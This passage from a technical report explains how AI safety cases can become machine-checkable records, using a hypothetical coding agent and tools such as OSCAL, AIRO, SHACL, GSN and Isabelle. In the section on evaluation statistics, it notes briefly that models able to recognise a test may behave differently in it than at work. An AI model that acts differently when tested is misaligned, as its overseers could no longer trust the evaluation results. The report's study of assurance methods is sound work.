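| Assessment | objectives to check, and methods for checking them |

The parameters are the most useful part for an AI safety case. The catalogue leaves each organisation to set their values. If a company sets the review interval to 12 months, a program can compare that with the date on the policy. The coding agent's permissions could work the same way, with a parameter that lists the folders the agent may write to.

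The assessment methods are much less precise. ServiceNow's *Oscal Catalog fields mapping*, the documentation for a commercial compliance tool, gives "examine" and "interview" as examples. For AC-1, an assessor might examine the policy to see whether it addresses management commitment, as the control requires. Under NIST's guidance, merely restating the controls doesn't count as a policy, so somebody has to read the document to decide whether it does more than that. An assessor could also interview the company's engineers about how carefully they read a command before confirming it. A program can check that the interview took place, but the assessor has to decide whether the answers are good enough.

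NIST designed OSCAL for security and privacy. According to NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, last updated in March 2025, the format might also suit safety, but nobody had explored that yet.

NIST is also adapting the controls to AI through overlays, sets of controls tailored to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in October 2026 the newest draft on the project's page was still an annotated outline from January, covering predictive AI.

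The agent overlay should eventually help with H1, because the overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It will probably help less with H2, where the victim of the malware is usually someone else. NIST has draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, but plans to map it to SP 800-53 only if resources allow (NIST, 2025).

The project also shows why records need stable identifiers. Until October 2026 it was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". An executive order then required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project but left its older documents unchanged. A program that matched documents by title would now treat the project as two.

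### Types of claim and argument

Lee and colleagues classify the parts of the safety case itself. Their taxonomy, published in January 2026, has three types of claim, each illustrated here with the coding agent:

- Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, or at least as safe as something else. ("The agent makes no more unrequested deletions than our engineers do.")
- Constrained claims state that it is safe within certain limits. ("The agent is safe as long as a person confirms its delete commands.")
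- Capability-based claims state that it is safe because it can't or won't do the harmful thing. ("The agent cannot write to the production server.")

Capability-based claims may rest on external controls or on the model's own behaviour. A filter that blocks requests for malware is an external control, while a model's trained refusal to write it is an intrinsic limit. A user might not notice the difference, but the company needs different evidence for each. Engineers can inspect the filter's rules, whereas they have to test trained refusal again whenever the model changes.

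The paper's abstract lists five types of argument, and its body adds a sixth, capability-oriented:

- Demonstrative: each safeguard meets its own criteria, and if the permissions fail, a person can still stop the command.
- Comparative: the new version of the agent does no worse than the old one, which the company has used safely for a year.
- Risk-based: the estimated chance of losing data is below the company's limit.
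- Causal: the agent emptied the wrong folder because it followed a junction, and since the engineers fixed that, it no longer does so.
- Capability-oriented: the agent has no access to the production server.
- Normative: the company follows a recognised safety standard.

The last of these can include a very strong premise that is easy to miss. In Lee and colleagues' example, the premises are that the system follows a safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". Accepting the second premise makes the rest of the safety case almost unnecessary.

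The taxonomy's categories overlap by design. Compliance with a framework, for instance, counts as both a risk-based and a normative argument. A schema based on the taxonomy must therefore allow several labels per argument, and two reviewers can choose different labels without either being wrong.

### Seven families of evidence

The evidence taxonomy has seven families. The examples are again for the coding agent.

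| Family | Example | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The agent completes 600 test episodes, and engineers count unrequested deletions | Do the tests resemble real work? |
| Comparative | The old and new versions do the same tasks | Did both have the same tools and permissions? |
| Model-based | A simulation estimates yearly data loss from the failure rates of the safeguards | Where do the failure rates come from? |
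| Expert-derived | Security specialists estimate how often employees will ask for malware | How much did they disagree? |
| Formal methods | A proof shows that the permission rules allow no write to the archive folder | Does the proof describe the real file system? |
| Operational | Logs cover the agent's first three months at the company | Which version produced them? |
| Mechanistic | Researchers trace the internal features that make the model refuse | Do the same features explain refusals outside the study? |

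One of Lee and colleagues' quality criteria for formal evidence is that the verified model matches the real system. A proof that ignored junctions would not meet this criterion.

The taxonomy comes from a literature review. Searches of four digital libraries produced 1,235 papers, and citations to and from nine key papers on AI safety cases produced another 807. After screening these, following up more references and excluding 11 low-quality studies, the team had 112 studies from before September 2025, plus seven supplementary works. Some of these studies use the categories explicitly. For others, the team inferred the category, which it acknowledges could introduce bias. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment, so the literature offers fewer examples to follow for operational evidence than for tests.

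Lee and colleagues tried out the taxonomy on one system, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of the two people who score each contract bid in a government office. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, both below the acceptance limit of 5%. They concluded that the office could safely adopt the system.

That trial shows that the taxonomy's designers can build a safety case with it. They used only one of the seven families, comparative evidence. Consistency is also a weak proxy for quality, because two reviewers can agree on a bad score. The 5% limit is ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues define the tested quantity as the difference between the two processes, but compare the AI process's own inconsistency rate, 2.8%, with the limit. If the limit applied to the difference, an inconsistency of 8% would pass. A schema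 that stored only "limit: 5%" would not record which reading was meant.

### What an evaluation record needs

Calling a test "empirical" gives an auditor little information about it. To interpret or repeat the test, the auditor needs at least the seven facts below. The entries are for the coding agent's deletion test, and the last column compares them with the checklist that *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes for reports on AI evaluations.

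| Field | Example entry | On the Audit Cards checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact version of the model and of the agent software | yes |
| Prompting and tools | standard instructions; command line; no network | yes |
| Test conditions | copy of the company's Linux server; permissions on; confirmation off | partly, under evaluation design |
| Sample | 30 tasks, each run 20 times | no |
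| Result | no unrequested deletions in 600 episodes | partly, under interpretation and summary |
| Date | 9 to 13 November 2026 | no |
| Who ran it | two of the company's engineers | yes, in more detail |

Staufer and colleagues based the checklist on 25 earlier works and on interviews with experts. It leaves out sample size partly because they refer readers to specialised guidance for each kind of test. It does cover much that the seven fields miss, including how much time and model access the evaluators had, who paid them, what they could not publish under their contract, and which changes would make the result obsolete. These questions matter here because the two engineers work for the company that wants to use the agent.

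Developers and outside evaluators have often left out such context. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes conflicts of interest. None of the reports stated what would make its results obsolete. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review.

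The checklist consists of open questions. A program could confirm that someone had answered them, but it would need separate fields for numbers, dates and versions to calculate anything from the answers.

### What 600 clean episodes show

Let p be the chance that the agent makes an unrequested deletion in one episode. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance of 600 independent episodes without a deletion is (1 − p)^600. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

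(1 − p)^600 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.995

p ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

If the true rate were higher than 0.5%, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives a quick estimate of this bound. Even so, if employees gave the agent 1,000 similar tasks a week, the test would still be compatible with about five unrequested deletions every week. The company would need about 30,000 clean episodes to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

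Even the 0.5% depends on several assumptions, and a schema has to record the facts behind them. Lee and colleagues note that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence (one episode doesn't affect or predict another) and stationarity (the underlying rate stays the same).

The company's episodes were probably not independent, because it ran 30 tasks 20 times each. If the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, the repeats would add no information, and the company would effectively have 30 trials. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 9.5%. The right bound for the real test is between 0.5% and 9.5%, depending on how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. The record should therefore include the number of distinct tasks as well as the total number of episodes.

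The tasks also have to represent the agent's real work. All 600 episodes ran on Linux, so they provide no direct evidence about Windows junctions. If a tenth of the company's work is on Windows and the agent's failure rate there is unknown, the overall rate could in principle exceed 10%. The schema would need to record the mix of operating systems and tasks in both testing and deployment to expose this gap. The agent must also behave in tests as it does at work, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

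Stationarity fails when someone updates the model, rewrites its instructions or widens its permissions. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often rely on models from outside suppliers, who may change them without notice. If the record lists exact versions and settings, software can compare them with the live system and flag the result as out of date when they differ.

The record should also define a failure. H1 covers data that the agent alters as well as data it deletes, but the engineers counted only deletions. If they checked for deletions by comparing lists of file names before and after each episode, they would have missed a file that the agent emptied but left in place. If their method caught only half of all deletions, the upper bound would double to about 1%. The record should define an episode as well, because a rate of 0.5% per short task becomes about 5% for a working day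 of ten such tasks.

Finally, the company must report every run. An agent that makes an unrequested deletion in 0.5% of episodes has only a 5% chance of completing 600 episodes without one, but if the engineers run the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The record must include the number of episodes planned before the test began and the results of all earlier runs on the same version.

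## How does a list of hazards become an ontology that software can reason over?

Existing AI hazard lists and safeguard catalogues are mostly sets of labelled records. Somebody has to rewrite them in a language with a defined logic before a reasoner can derive anything from them. Most AI risk ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. OWL is good at applying general rules, but its treatment of missing information makes it unsuitable for checking that every hazard has a claim.

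### H1 in triples

An OWL file contains triples, which are statements with a subject, a property and a value. Here is H1, the hazard that the coding agent deletes or alters data nobody asked it to change, in the terms of the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), with some names simplified:

```turtle
ex:codingAgent         a                          airo:AISystem .
ex:codingAgent         airo:hasRisk               ex:dataLossRisk .
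ex:H1                  a                          airo:Hazard .
ex:H1                  airo:isRiskSourceFor       ex:dataLossRisk .
ex:dataLossRisk        airo:hasConsequence        ex:lostBillingRecords .
ex:lostBillingRecords  airo:hasImpact             ex:wrongInvoices .
ex:limitedPermissions  airo:mitigatesRiskConcept  ex:H1 .
ex:humanConfirmation   airo:mitigatesRiskConcept  ex:H1 .
```

The prefix "ex:" marks the company's own names, and "airo:" marks AIRO's. The word "a" means "is a", so the first line places the coding agent in the class of AI systems. A class is a set of things, which are called individuals in OWL. H1 is an individual in the class of hazards. Properties such as "hasConsequence" link one individual to another.

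So far this is just a database. An ontology adds general statements, from which a reasoner can draw conclusions:

- *Every hazard is a risk source.* The reasoner infers that H1 is a risk source, so a search for risk sources will find it.
- *Whatever mitigates a hazard is a safeguard.* If an engineer records that the refusal test mitigates H2 (helping a user write malware), the reasoner doesn't object. It concludes that the refusal test is a safeguard.
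- *Nothing is both a test and a safeguard.* Now the engineer's entry produces a contradiction, provided that the file also lists the refusal test as a test.
- *Any AI system that can write to company data has H1 as a relevant hazard.* If the company buys an invoicing assistant next month and records its write access, the reasoner attaches H1 to it.

The last statement is a rule. In the notation of description logic, the branch of logic behind OWL, it reads:

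AISystem ⊓ ∃canWriteTo.CompanyData ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{H1}

Any AI system that can write to some company data (the two conditions on the left) also has the property on the right.

### AIRO's chain from source to impact

AIRO comes from a group at Trinity College Dublin. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe the current version. They took its concepts from the AI Act where they could, and from international standards where the Act gave no definition. It has 56 classes, 61 object properties, which link two things, and three data properties, which attach a plain value such as a date. About half of its core concepts describe how people use an AI system, including its purpose, its users and the people it affects. The rest describe risk, as a chain:

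| Class | Meaning in AIRO | For H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk; hazards and threats are two kinds | The agent deletes or alters data nobody asked it to change |
| Risk | A state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm | The company may lose billing data |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | A month of billing records is gone |
| Impact | The effect of the consequence on people, society or the environment | Customers get wrong invoices |
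| Risk control | A measure that detects, mitigates or eliminates any of the above | Limited permissions; human confirmation |

Consequence and impact are separate concepts because the ISO standards address risk to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a company's lost revenue is a consequence, and a customer's wrong invoice is an impact.

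A risk control can act anywhere in the chain. Limited permissions act on H1, while a backup reduces the consequence of the deletion but does not prevent it. The hazard record's "safeguards" field would list both without showing where each one acts.

AIRO supplies the structure but few actual hazards. The hazards are in a companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), whose 402 classes include 118 purposes for AI systems but only 44 risk sources, 20 risk controls, five impacts and four consequences. The emphasis on purposes makes sense for the AI Act, under which whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Golpayegani and colleagues did not aim for an exhaustive list, and MIT's repository has far more risks, though many overlap.

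A W3C community group has since extended its Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) to AI, adding concepts from AIRO and VAIR. DPV began as a way to describe the processing of personal data under European privacy law. According to W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026), it now has 9,982 concepts. More than half are locations, but the risk extension has 565, the AI extension 257 and the AI Act extension 191. A company that already uses DPV for its privacy records could describe H1 in the same vocabulary. So far, Golpayegani and colleagues have found only two studies that reuse AIRO through DPV.

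### How the Dublin group evaluated AIRO and VAIR

Ontology engineers usually begin with competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. The Dublin group wrote four sets, covering whether a system is high-risk, what its intended purpose is, how to document the system and its risks, and how to register it in the EU's database. AIRO and VAIR can answer all four sets, but the questions concern compliance with the AI Act, so correct answers don't show that a system's safeguards work.

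The group also ran two reasoners, which found no contradictions, and two scanners. FOOPS! scores how easily other people can find and reuse an ontology, and it gave both ontologies full marks. OOPS! looks for common modelling mistakes, and it left several warnings that the group attributed to deliberate choices or dismissed as false alarms. One warning that matters for safety cases is that AIRO doesn't declare some of its classes disjoint, so they can share members. The group allowed this because some things do belong to two classes. Human confirmation, for example, is a safeguard against H1, but it can also be a source of risk if tired engineers approve commands without reading them. Without these declarations, however, a reasoner will also accept some entries that are wrong.

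Finally, the group modelled three systems:

- Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams.
- Uber's face recognition check on its drivers, which failed to recognise some drivers from ethnic minorities, who then lost their jobs.
- VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again.

Officers could raise VioGén's risk scores but mostly trusted them despite warning signs. Outside investigators found this over-reliance, and AIRO can record it. The exercise didn't test whether the ontology would have led anyone to look for it beforehand, or whether a second team would model the same system in the same way. The second question is a concern because reviewers often disagree about incident labels. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a few illustrative examples instead of a comprehensive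 set of real ones.

Of 63 works that cite AIRO, 22 reuse it, and the users include research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs. This is good evidence that other people find the structure convenient, but little evidence that the resulting hazard records are right.

### General-purpose models fall outside its scope

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which have an intended purpose, and for general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many different systems. AIRO has a class for general-purpose models but covers risk management only for systems, because the Act prescribes a different process for models. DPV 2.3 also added terms for general-purpose AI, large language models and AI agents, but these terms only name kinds of AI and don't list their hazards.

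This is a serious gap for a safety case about a frontier model. The coding agent fits AIRO reasonably well, since it is a system with a purpose, users and a company that runs it. But its developer has to decide whether to release the underlying model before knowing who will use it or what for. The parts of AIRO that deal with the AI Act may be of little use even for the agent, because the Act's high-risk list covers areas such as education, employment and policing, and an ordinary coding assistant would probably fall outside them.

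The Act is also of limited use for finding hazards in the systems it does cover. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split its requirements for high-risk systems into 87 separate obligations. Four raters classified these and found that only a minority directly addressed a risk source specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most of the others required a process or a document; for example, the instructions for use must include the provider's contact details. An ontology that followed the Act closely would therefore be more useful for checking that paperwork exists than for identifying what could go wrong.

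Some evidence also suggests that AIRO's structure isn't essential for every task. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) had five language models turn three AI policy documents into networks of linked concepts and then use these to answer 42 questions. Each model built one network with categories from AIRO and another with categories it created itself. Both kinds of network improved the answers of all five models, as scored by GPT-4.1 mini, one of the five. For three of the models, their own categories did as well as AIRO's or slightly better. GPT-5 mini's average score out of 5 was 4.38 without a network, 4.56 with AIRO's categories and 4.68 with its own.

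The test is weak evidence against using AIRO as a basis for safety cases. Baldwin and Ghanavati used only seven of its classes and merged hazards into a general "risk" category, so AIRO's finer distinctions could not help. They also tested whether a model could find and explain policy text, which doesn't require a reasoner. Shared categories would matter more for comparing two companies' records, which the test didn't measure. One of the five models generated 47 categories of its own, many of which it used only once.

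### IBM's risk atlas

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) is less tied to the AI Act. It sorts risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, operation or outputs, or in non-technical matters such as governance. IBM has since added a category for agents. The ontology behind the atlas is written in LinkML, a modelling language that software can convert into OWL.

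*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying tool, which brings together nine taxonomies, including MIT's. The tool links entries in different taxonomies and can mark each link as an exact, close, broader, narrower or related match. For example, it links "hallucination" in IBM's atlas to "confabulation" in NIST's taxonomy. These links could help a company compare hazard lists without requiring everyone to adopt the same categories.

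IBM took its definition of risk from AIRO and DPV, but its own ontology has different strengths. An April 2025 copy of IBM's *ai-risk-ontology* has classes for AI models, large language models, agents, evaluations and evaluation results, all of which a frontier safety case needs, but no separate class for hazards. A user would have to enter H1 as a "risk" and put the chain from source to impact in the description, where a reasoner can't use it.

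The two also differ in how they assign hazards to a system. A user of IBM's tool describes the intended use in ordinary language, a language model picks the relevant risks from a taxonomy, and the user reviews them. This is quick, and it can catch a hazard that no rule covers. But an auditor who wants to know why H1 is missing from the results has no rule to inspect, and would have to rely on the model's own explanation. There is little evidence of how well the tool works. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to an online demonstration and positive informal feedback. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), itself one of the taxonomies in IBM's tool, calls the atlas one of the most operationally serious frameworks, but objects that sorting risks by origin makes them harder to match with regulations, which are organised by type of harm.

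### When a language model writes the rules

Writing OWL rules by hand takes someone who knows both the hazards and the logic. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Sunder, 2026) tests whether a language model can write them. At Siemens, where the three work, each AI project has a questionnaire with 33 yes-or-no answers, and experts apply 63 rules to decide which hazards are relevant. One rule flags hallucination for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video.

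Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, translated the rules into OWL, using AIRO and Siemens's own extension of it. HermiT, a reasoner, then tested each rule against the ontology and a sample project, and the researchers returned any errors to the model. It tried three patterns:

| Pattern | What the rule states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent class | Systems that meet the conditions make up the class "hallucination risk profile" | HermiT rejected it as inconsistent |
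| Subclass | Systems that meet the conditions are hallucination hazards | HermiT classified the sample chatbot as a hazard |
| Property value | Systems that meet the conditions have hallucination as a relevant hazard | It worked |

The rule for H1 above follows the third pattern. Under the second pattern, the reasoner would conclude that the coding agent *is* an unrequested deletion. HermiT detected no contradiction in this kind of conclusion, because no statement ruled out an AI system being a hazard. The researchers noticed the mistake only because they had a sample project and knew what the answer should be.

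Goyal and colleagues say the first failure occurred because the model used one name for both a class and an individual. That may not be the whole explanation, because OWL 2, the current version of the language, permits this, and VAIR does it by design.

In a test on two projects, 50 finished rules identified 42 hazards in an invented HR chatbot, designed to trigger as many rules as possible, and 11 in a real voice assistant. For 15 representative rules, the results on both projects matched the experts' assessment exactly. Each run took less than a second.

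These are good results for a small test, but they show only that the OWL version reproduces Siemens's existing rules. If the questionnaire never asks whether a system can delete data, no translation of it will flag H1. Every rule also needed at least one correction. The errors were of five types:

- The model used one name for both a class and an individual.
- It got an address slightly wrong, so that an editing program failed to load part of the ontology and gave no warning.
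- It turned AI systems into hazards.
- It labelled a project's output with the general term "modality" instead of "text", so rules about text never fired.
- It put the rules and the project data in one file, which worked on a single computer but would cause trouble in a database that keeps them apart.

Someone reading the file could not see four of the five mistakes, and could only partly see the fifth, the wrong address. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, although Goyal and colleagues did not compare models. The "modality" error is the most dangerous in a safety case because the reasoner just returned fewer hazards, so a project with a mislabelled output looked the same as one without the hazard.

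### What a missing statement means

OWL makes the open-world assumption, which treats anything not on a list as unknown. A botanist's list of plants found in a forest works this way, since a species missing from it may still grow there. A train timetable instead relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not listed as false, so if it shows no train at 9:15, there isn't one.

A reasoner could rule out H1 in the archive folder only because the ontology included an explicit statement that the agent has no write access there. If the ontology had only listed the folders the agent can write to, without the archive, the reasoner could not have ruled out H1 there.

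For hazards, this caution is right. Nobody should conclude that an agent can't leak passwords because "leaks passwords" isn't in the file. For checking a safety case it is a problem, because a missing claim is exactly what the check should find. Suppose the company adds this rule to its ontology:

Hazard ⊑ ∃isAddressedBy.Claim

Suppose an ontology includes the rule that every hazard is addressed by some claim. Someone adds H3, leaked passwords, but forgets to write a claim for it. The reasoner reports no error because it treats the rule as true and infers that a claim about H3 exists, even though nobody has named one. It would find a contradiction only if someone explicitly stated that no claim addresses H3. That person would already have to know the claim was missing, so the check can't reveal the omission.

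OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. Suppose the ontology gives every hazard exactly one severity level, and two reviewers enter "low" and "high" for H1. Unless the ontology states that the two levels are different, the reasoner infers that they are the same.

### Closing the world with SHACL

The company therefore needs a second kind of check, which treats the file as complete. W3C's language for this is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A shape describes what a record must look like, and a program called a validator compares the data with it. This shape requires a claim for every hazard:

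```turtle
ex:HazardNeedsClaim
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass airo:Hazard ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:isAddressedBy ;
        sh:class ex:Claim ;
        sh:minCount 1
    ] .
```

With this target class, the validator examines every hazard. For each one, it follows the property "isAddressedBy", checks that each value is a claim, and counts the values. H3 has no linked claim, so the validation report lists H3, the property and the violated constraint. A second shape that targets claims and requires a hazard for each would cover the other half of the proposal's rule.

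OWL and SHACL work best in sequence. An OWL reasoner first infers which hazards apply to the agent, and a SHACL validator then checks that each hazard has a claim. The requirement that each hazard have a claim should stay out of the OWL rules, because some programs write an inferred claim into the data as an unnamed placeholder, which the validator could count as a real claim.

The validator also depends on correct labels. If the colleague enters H3 as a "risk" instead of a "hazard", the validator doesn't check it against the shape, and the file passes. The same can happen if H3 is labelled "credential leak" and the statement that credential leaks are hazards is in a file that the validator hasn't loaded. W3C's *SHACL Core* (2026), the draft of the next version, doesn't require validators to reason beyond following subclass links. A shape file can specify further reasoning, but a validator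 that doesn't support it must report a failure. A file with no hazards also passes, because there is nothing to check.

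## How can a safety argument be linked to a hazard ontology?

A program can find hazards that no claim addresses only if the claims, like the hazards, are records with their own identifiers and links. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a good starting point because it already divides an argument into labelled parts. One research group has rewritten GSN as an ontology, and another has implemented a related standard in a proof assistant. Connecting such an argument to a list of hazards takes only a few extra links, and researchers in Dresden have published software that checks links of this kind for medical devices.

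### The coding agent's argument in GSN

GSN has six core elements, which Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe along with the arrows that connect them.

| Element | Shape | What it presents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | a claim | The model refuses requests for malware |
| Strategy | parallelogram | how a goal follows from the goals below it | Argue over each hazard in turn |
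| Solution | circle | a reference to evidence | Refusal test |
| Context | rounded rectangle | information that readers need, or a document | Agent version 2.1 |
| Assumption | oval marked A | a statement left unsupported on purpose | Reviewers read each command before they confirm it |
| Justification | oval marked J | the reason for a choice in the argument | The hazards have largely separate safeguards |

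A "supported by" arrow leads from a goal or strategy down to whatever supports it. An "in context of" arrow leads sideways to context, assumptions and justifications.

The company starts with its top goal, that the coding agent is acceptably safe to use on its systems. A reader needs to know which agent and which hazards, so the company attaches its hazard list and the version number as context. It then chooses a strategy and keeps splitting goals until it can point to evidence for each one:

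```
G1  The coding agent is acceptably safe to use on the company's systems
|   context: agent version 2.1; the company's hazard list
|
+-- S1  Argue over each hazard in turn
    |   justification: the hazards have largely separate safeguards
    |
    +-- G2  H1 (unrequested data changes) is adequately controlled
    |   +-- G4  The agent cannot write to the production server
    |   |       solution: permission settings
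    |   +-- G5  Elsewhere, it rarely tries to make unrequested changes
    |   |       solution: deletion test
    |   +-- G6  A person stops the unrequested changes it does try to make
    |           solution: confirmation log
    |           assumption A1: reviewers read each command
    |                          before they confirm it
    |
    +-- G3  H2 (help with malware) is adequately controlled
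        +-- G7  The model refuses requests for malware
        |       solution: refusal test
        +-- G8  The agent cannot send malware to other computers
                (undeveloped)
```

"Undeveloped" means that nobody has argued for G8 yet. On a diagram it would have a hollow diamond underneath.

The standard requires a goal to be a full sentence and a solution to be a noun phrase. Writing goals as sentences is useful because people can disagree with "the model refuses requests for malware" but not with "refusal test". The layout also exposes a weak point in G6. The confirmation log shows that the agent asked for confirmation in all 500 tests, but only the assumption covers whether anyone read what they were confirming.

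The diagram doesn't show which refusal test the company means or which version of the agent it ran on. Wei and colleagues trace this limitation to GSN's origins in printed documents, which referred to other documents by name.

### GSN as an ontology

In *OntoGSN* (2025), Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues translated version 3 of the GSN standard into OWL. They went through the standard sentence by sentence three times, and turned descriptions of elements and links into classes and properties, and sentences with words such as "must" or "should" into rules. The result has 468 assertions and 58 rules. The core notation accounts for 152 of the assertions, and most of the others cover extensions for reusable patterns, modules, confidence and challenges.

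One of the rules, in plain English:

- If A is an assumption,
- and A is not true,
- and B is in context of A,
- then B is not true.

If the company learns that its reviewers click "yes" without reading, it marks A1 as false, and a rule engine marks G6 as false too. The ontology has no matching rule for true assumptions. Confirming that reviewers read every command would not make G6 true, because they can still misjudge one.

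Blocking "true" from spreading is clearly right, but spreading "false" is cruder, because a claim can be true even if one of the reasons for believing it is wrong. The company should therefore treat a "false" label from this rule as "no longer supported". The ontology has a more precise rule for goals higher in the argument. If a goal marked as true rests on one marked as false, this rule flags the upper goal as "not valid", meaning that the argument for it is unsound, but leaves its truth value unchanged. This suits G2 because the permissions might control H1 well enough without human confirmation.

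Other rules deal with defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt part of a case. Suppose an engineer adds the goal "Reviewers approve commands without reading them" and links it to A1 as a challenge. Once someone marks the challenge as true, A1 is "in doubt". If the challenge is also fully developed, A1 is "defeated".

In the ontology file itself, Bueno Momčilović's *OntoGSN* (2025), the rule for defeat checks that a challenge is developed and that its target is in doubt, but not that this particular challenge is true. A true but undeveloped challenge and a developed but false one can therefore defeat A1 together. The file also defines every goal or solution as a defeater, so a reasoner would conclude that G1, the company's top claim, is a defeater. A query for doubts should follow the "challenges" links and ignore the defeater class.

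To decide what the ontology should be able to answer, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 competency questions, five each for assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors. Many come from an example about whether a language model resists attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An auditor should be able to:

- mark everything under the goal "Attack Resistance" as invalid
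- list the lowest-level goals, solutions and evidence under that goal
- find elements that mention "Jailbreak" and need a defeater
- mark everything connected to a valid benchmark dataset as valid
- find solutions backed by a confidence argument that mentions "Perplexity", a measure of how much a text surprises a language model.

Two of these change the safety case instead of reading it, so an auditor should probably work on a copy. Marking elements as valid because they are connected to a valid dataset is especially risky. The ontology's designers left that inference out of the automatic rules, and this step makes it by hand, even though a bad argument can use a sound dataset.

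The queries also depend on wording. The jailbreak query searches the text of each defeater for that word, so it would miss a doubt that an engineer phrased as "users can talk the model out of refusing". Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues acknowledge that the ontology doesn't check what the statements mean.

The engineers' questions are closer to what a company would run every week. One finds lowest-level goals without a solution, and another finds solutions added more than 180 days ago. The paper describes the second as comparing dates in a property called "published", but in version 1.2.1 of the ontology "published" is a true-or-false property of whole arguments. A company would therefore have to add its own date property.

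### What a proof assistant can check

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the software standards consortium Object Management Group, covers GSN and similar notations and adds much of what GSN leaves out. Each item of evidence is a record with a version and a date, and it can link to the activity that produced it and the person who led that activity. Claims have a status, such as "assumed" (for A1) or "needs support" (for G8). The links between claims are also treated as assertions, so a reviewer can accept that the model refuses 97% of malware requests and still challenge the inference from that to "H2 is adequately controlled".

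Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and which checks every step. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, built a first version of SACM inside it. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, then extended it. An engineer enters each claim, link and piece of evidence as a command, and Isabelle reports errors during typing. For example, it rejects:

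- a link with no target
- a link to a claim that doesn't exist
- a link to evidence where the standard requires a claim
- any reference to an element that has itself failed.

The last of these makes errors cascade, which is useful when something changes. Suppose the company writes its permission rules in Isabelle, proves that they allow no write to the production server, and cites the theorem as evidence for G4. If an administrator later widens the permissions and someone updates the model, the proof fails. The evidence record that cites it then fails too, and the company finds out that G4 has lost its support.

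The safety case records that G4, G5 and G6 support G2, but Isabelle does not check whether G2 follows from them. Foster and colleagues deliberately kept the safety case outside Isabelle's logic so that engineers could mix formal statements with ordinary English. Someone who hears that a proof assistant has checked the safety case could easily assume that this step was proved.

Foster and colleagues tested the system on Tokeneer, a security station that controls a door using cards and fingerprints. Tokeneer is a well-known success for formal methods. Its developers had specified it mathematically, and it had passed an independent assessment at the fifth of seven levels of a security standard. Even so, Foster and colleagues had to add several conditions missing from the original specification before they could prove that it met three of its six security requirements, including that an alarm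 sounds whenever the door is insecure.

That is good evidence that formalization can find gaps that experts missed. But Tokeneer has a specification that lists what it does in each state, and a language model has nothing comparable. Proofs are realistic for the coding agent's permission rules but not for refusal. Foster and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully formalize a safety case, because people still have to judge informally whether a formal model matches the real system.

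### Tying evidence to a model version

AI companies change their models much more often than anyone changes a secure door. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes the Composable Assurance Framework for the automated pipelines that train, test and release models. Each test result becomes a "formal safety assertion" with six fields. For the coding agent's refusal test, they might be:

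| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Refusal.Malware |
| Description | The model refuses requests for malware |
| Metric | Share of test requests refused |
| Value | 0.97 |
| Evidence | Hash of the model file; location of the test log |
| Context | Test set and settings |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a mismatch will show if someone attaches the result to a newer model. A company needs the model file to check the hash, so one that uses a supplier's model over the internet has to trust the supplier's version number.

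Zhao then defines three kinds of rule for combining assertions. Propagation rules determine what a result means after someone changes the data or model it describes. Aggregation rules combine results for several components. Dependency rules make one assertion conditional on others.

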